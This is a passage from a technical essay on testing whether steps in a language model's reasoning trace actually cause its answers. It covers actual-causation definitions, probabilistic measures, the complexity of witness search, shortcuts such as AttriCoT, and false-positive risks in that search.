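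The second story is another case of preemption. In the trace-first model, R is zero although every right answer comes from the trace. The excess fraction applies a but-for test to a whole distribution, so it also misses causes that have a backup. Blocking or freezing the backup before measuring the two probabilities would help here too.

The bound also assumes that, when the fact is present, the model reaches the answer without the fact's influence no more often than it would if the fact were absent. Bürger and colleagues state this assumption openly. It is fairly safe when the experimenter leaves out a fact, but much less safe when the experimenter plants an error, because the error may mislead the model. If the model would have answered 17 with probability 0.85 given no trace, then much of the drop to 0.6 comes from the harm done by the wrong trace. Comparing the intact trace with an uninformative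 one would give an R of only about 6%.

The measure has been quite useful when applied to facts in the prompt. In the thyroid experiments, Bürger and colleagues estimate that the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses that needed a trace, and that one clinical fact influenced at least 24%. But nobody can identify any particular diagnosis as one of the 19%.

### Definitions with chance built in

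Beckers (2025), in *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, lets an equation give a set of possible values instead of one. An outcome then depends on an event if the outcome *might* have been different had the event been different. In the example, a corrupted trace can lead to an answer of either 17 or 18, so the answer depends on the trace.

Beckers handles backups by simplifying the model. In the Suzy and Billy example, he deletes the arrow from "Billy's rock hits" to "bottle shatters" and replaces its contribution with chance. The bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits, but otherwise it may or may not. Suzy's throw is a cause because the bottle might not have shattered without it.

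He allows deleting an arrow only if that removes all of one variable's influence on another. The arrow from Suzy's hit to the bottle can't be deleted, because her hit would still affect the bottle by stopping Billy's. The trace-first model has the same equations as the bottle example, so one can delete the arrow from RD to the answer, and the trace is a cause.

Sets of possible values are too coarse for sampled text, because a language model gives almost every token at least a tiny probability. If deleting a comma from the trace leaves the answer 17 with a probability of 0.9, the answer still "might have been different", so the comma counts as a cause. We would have to ignore values below some probability, and even then the definition would treat a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 the same as a fall from 0.9 to 0.89.

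Urbaniak and colleagues use actual probabilities. In their version of the modified definition, the researcher lists *suspects*, the variables that may be causes, and *witnesses*, the variables that may be frozen. Their own measure, probabilistic causal impact, averages over randomly chosen suspects, witnesses and alternative values instead of checking whether *some* witness reveals a dependence. It also averages over the model's random noise and combines a test of necessity with one of sufficiency.

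They use a version of Alice's case to show what the witnesses add. In it, the bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men. With good credit, her probability of getting the loan would have been 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, because the bank turns down 10% of women who pass. If she had been a man with bad credit, it would have been 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, because the bank accepts 5% of men who fail. Her credit therefore looks more important than her gender, although the bank probably never checked it. If we hold fixed that she did not fail a check, her gender looks more important.

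The average gives degrees of responsibility, but these depend on how the researcher draws the witnesses. In the trace-first model, corrupting the trace changes the answer only if RD is frozen. Suppose the pool contains RD and 19 variables that make no difference. If each variable has an even chance of being frozen, the necessity test succeeds half the time. If the researcher freezes one variable at a time, the test succeeds one time in 20. In both cases the trace is a cause under the modified definition, so a low average may only mean that few witnesses reveal the effect.

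### A million possible witnesses

If 20 variables might be frozen, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 sets to try, including the empty one. At one run per second, trying them all takes about 12 days. With 40 variables, it takes about 35,000 years. The original and updated definitions also allow variables to be set to different values. Each of 20 two-valued variables can then be left alone, set to 0 or set to 1, which gives 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, contingencies.

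Halpern proves that checking whether a single event is a cause under the modified definition is *NP-complete*. A problem is in the class NP if someone can quickly check a proposed solution. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and no known method solves every case quickly. Here, the difficulty is in finding a witness, since a proposed one is quick to check.

Under the older definitions, the sufficiency condition can make even a proposed witness slow to check, so deciding whether something is a cause is generally in a class called Σ₂ᴾ, one level above NP. For causes with several events, one must also check that no smaller set would do, which leads to the classes D₁ᴾ and D₂ᴾ. *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) introduced D₂ᴾ to classify the updated definition.

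| Definition | Causes of any size | Single events | Single events, two-valued variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | NP-complete |
| Updated | D₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Σ₂ᴾ-complete |
| Modified | D₁ᴾ-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

The first two entries for the original definition are the same because its causes are always single events.

#### What the hardness results imply

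These results concern the worst case, which Halpern's proof illustrates. A variable X₀ is 0, and X₁ to Xₙ copy it. The outcome is Y = X₀ ∧ F, where F can be any logical formula about the copies. To show that X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1 and look for copies to hold at 0 so that F becomes true. If F is X₁ ∧ ¬X₂, holding X₂ at 0 is enough. If F is long and complicated, finding the right copies is as hard as any problem in NP.

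A trace for a school-maths problem is unlikely to contain anything like that, and simpler structures can be much easier to check. *Actual causality in fault trees* proves that, in models built only from "and" and "or", the time needed to check a proposed cause under the modified definition grows only polynomially with the size of the model. For a cause with five events, the check takes six runs: one removes all five to confirm that the outcome disappears, and the other five each restore a single event to confirm that the outcome returns. Checking is still NP-complete under the older definitions, and finding *all* the causes can still take exponential time.

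The model in which both routes operate is of this easy kind, but the trace-first model is not, because its direct route runs only if the answer has *not* drawn on the trace. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the preemption cases, where freezing matters most. A model with five variables is easy to search even without it.

The results can also understate the difficulty because they assume that the searcher can read the equations, while an experimenter with a neural network can often only intervene and observe what happens. If only one of the million sets reveals a dependence, and testing the others gives no clue to which one, any method has to try about half of them on average.

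### Ways to search less

Under the modified definition, freezing a variable at its actual value makes no difference if the candidate cause could not have affected it. A researcher testing one step of a trace can therefore ignore all the earlier steps. For the 11th step of 21, that leaves ten later steps, which form 1,024 possible sets to freeze.

Freezing everything that comes later, or only small sets, would reduce the search further, but these shortcuts aren't reliable for traces. In the largest test by Urbaniak and colleagues, adding variables to a successful witness never spoiled it, so small sets were enough. Exact search reached its 60-minute limit at 17 variables, while their sampling method still found the right causes 85% of the time with 89 variables. In the trace-first model, however, adding a variable can spoil a witness. Freezing RD reveals that the trace is a cause, but freezing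 RT as well hides it again, because the answer then keeps what it had taken from the trace. Sampling can also miss rare witnesses, since if only one set in a million works, 10,000 random draws will find it about 1% of the time.

Grouping steps is simpler. Dividing twenty steps into five groups leaves 32 sets to check instead of about a million. But if a group contains both a step that has to be frozen and one that has to stay free, no combination of frozen groups reveals the dependence. Grouping also changes the variables, which can change the verdict for reasons unrelated to the search.

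A researcher can also list a few plausible witnesses beforehand, such as the direct route's contribution and any later line that repeats the result. If changing a single step changes the answer while one of these witnesses is held fixed at its actual value, the step is a cause under the modified definition, even if the list is incomplete. If the answer never changes, the test shows only that none of the listed witnesses worked.

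A short list can mislead when a cause consists of several events. If the researcher studying the trace-first model leaves RD off the list, corrupting the trace alone seems to have no effect, and so does disabling the direct route, but doing both makes the answer wrong. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that the trace and the direct route were jointly a cause, even though the direct route was idle.

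#### Fitting a model to a sample of interventions

AttriCoT, the method of Wei and colleagues, tries a small sample of interventions and fits a structural model to the results. It works as follows:

1. Split the question and the trace into units, such as sentences.
2. Remove one unit at a time, leave all the others as they were, and run the shortened text through the model.
3. Record how the removal changes the average log-probability of the tokens in each later unit, including the answer.
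4. Fit a linear equation for each unit of the output, with a weight for every earlier unit.

A five-sentence question with a 20-step trace needs 25 such runs, plus one for the original text, whereas trying every combination would take over 33 million. The runs need no sampling, because the model only assigns probabilities to existing text. On school-maths problems, the resulting weights predicted the effects of removing units better than those of an earlier masking method, by up to 15–30% depending on the model.

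Under the modified definition, removing a step while keeping the later ones uses a witness that holds the words of all the later steps fixed. Letting the model rewrite everything after the removed step uses the empty witness. Neither test is safe alone. With the first test, for example, if a trace contains "12" and later "12 + 5 = 17", removing the first 12 while the 17 stays in place may have no effect on the answer, even though the 17 came from it.

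The fitted weights are therefore most useful for deciding which steps to examine. But a researcher who rules out every step with a small weight will also rule out steps that back each other up, since removing either alone has little effect. Testing pairs would catch many of these, and 20 steps have only 190 pairs. The linear model has no terms for pairs, but Wei and colleagues say other models could replace it.

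### Finding a witness by luck

Searching through more witnesses also raises the risk of a false positive when the researcher estimates probabilities from samples. The definitions require only one witness that reveals a dependence, and each witness tested is another chance to mistake noise for an effect. If each test has a 5% chance of a false positive, 20 independent tests have a 64% chance of producing at least one.

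Bürger and colleagues calculated the false positive rate for a rule that counts a difference of at least 0.08 as an effect. When there is no real effect, the rule reports one up to 14% of the time with 100 sampled traces per condition, and at most 0.018% of the time with 1,000. The second rate is low for a single test, but over 1,024 witnesses the chance of at least one false positive could reach about 17% if the tests were independent. A search through all 1,048,576 witnesses could produce about 190 false positives.

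A stricter threshold for each test reduces the risk. So does finding a witness in one set of data and confirming it in another. Bürger and colleagues split their data in this way for a related problem. They selected the facts with large enough effects in one batch of traces, then measured those facts again on a fresh batch, because such selection tends to favor facts whose effects the first batch overestimated (the winner's curse). In a witness search, the researcher would pick the most promising witness from the first batch and test it once on the second. This doubles the number of samples per condition if the batches are of equal size, but the size of the search no longer inflates the final test's false-positive rate.

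Fresh samples don't rule out an effect that is real but irrelevant. A search through thousands of frozen combinations will probably put the network into some states it never normally reaches, where the answer may change every time for reasons unrelated to the trace. One check is to run the same search on a line that should not matter, such as a remark about the weather in the middle of a sum. If the search finds a witness for that line too, a witness for one of the real steps is weak evidence that the model used it.
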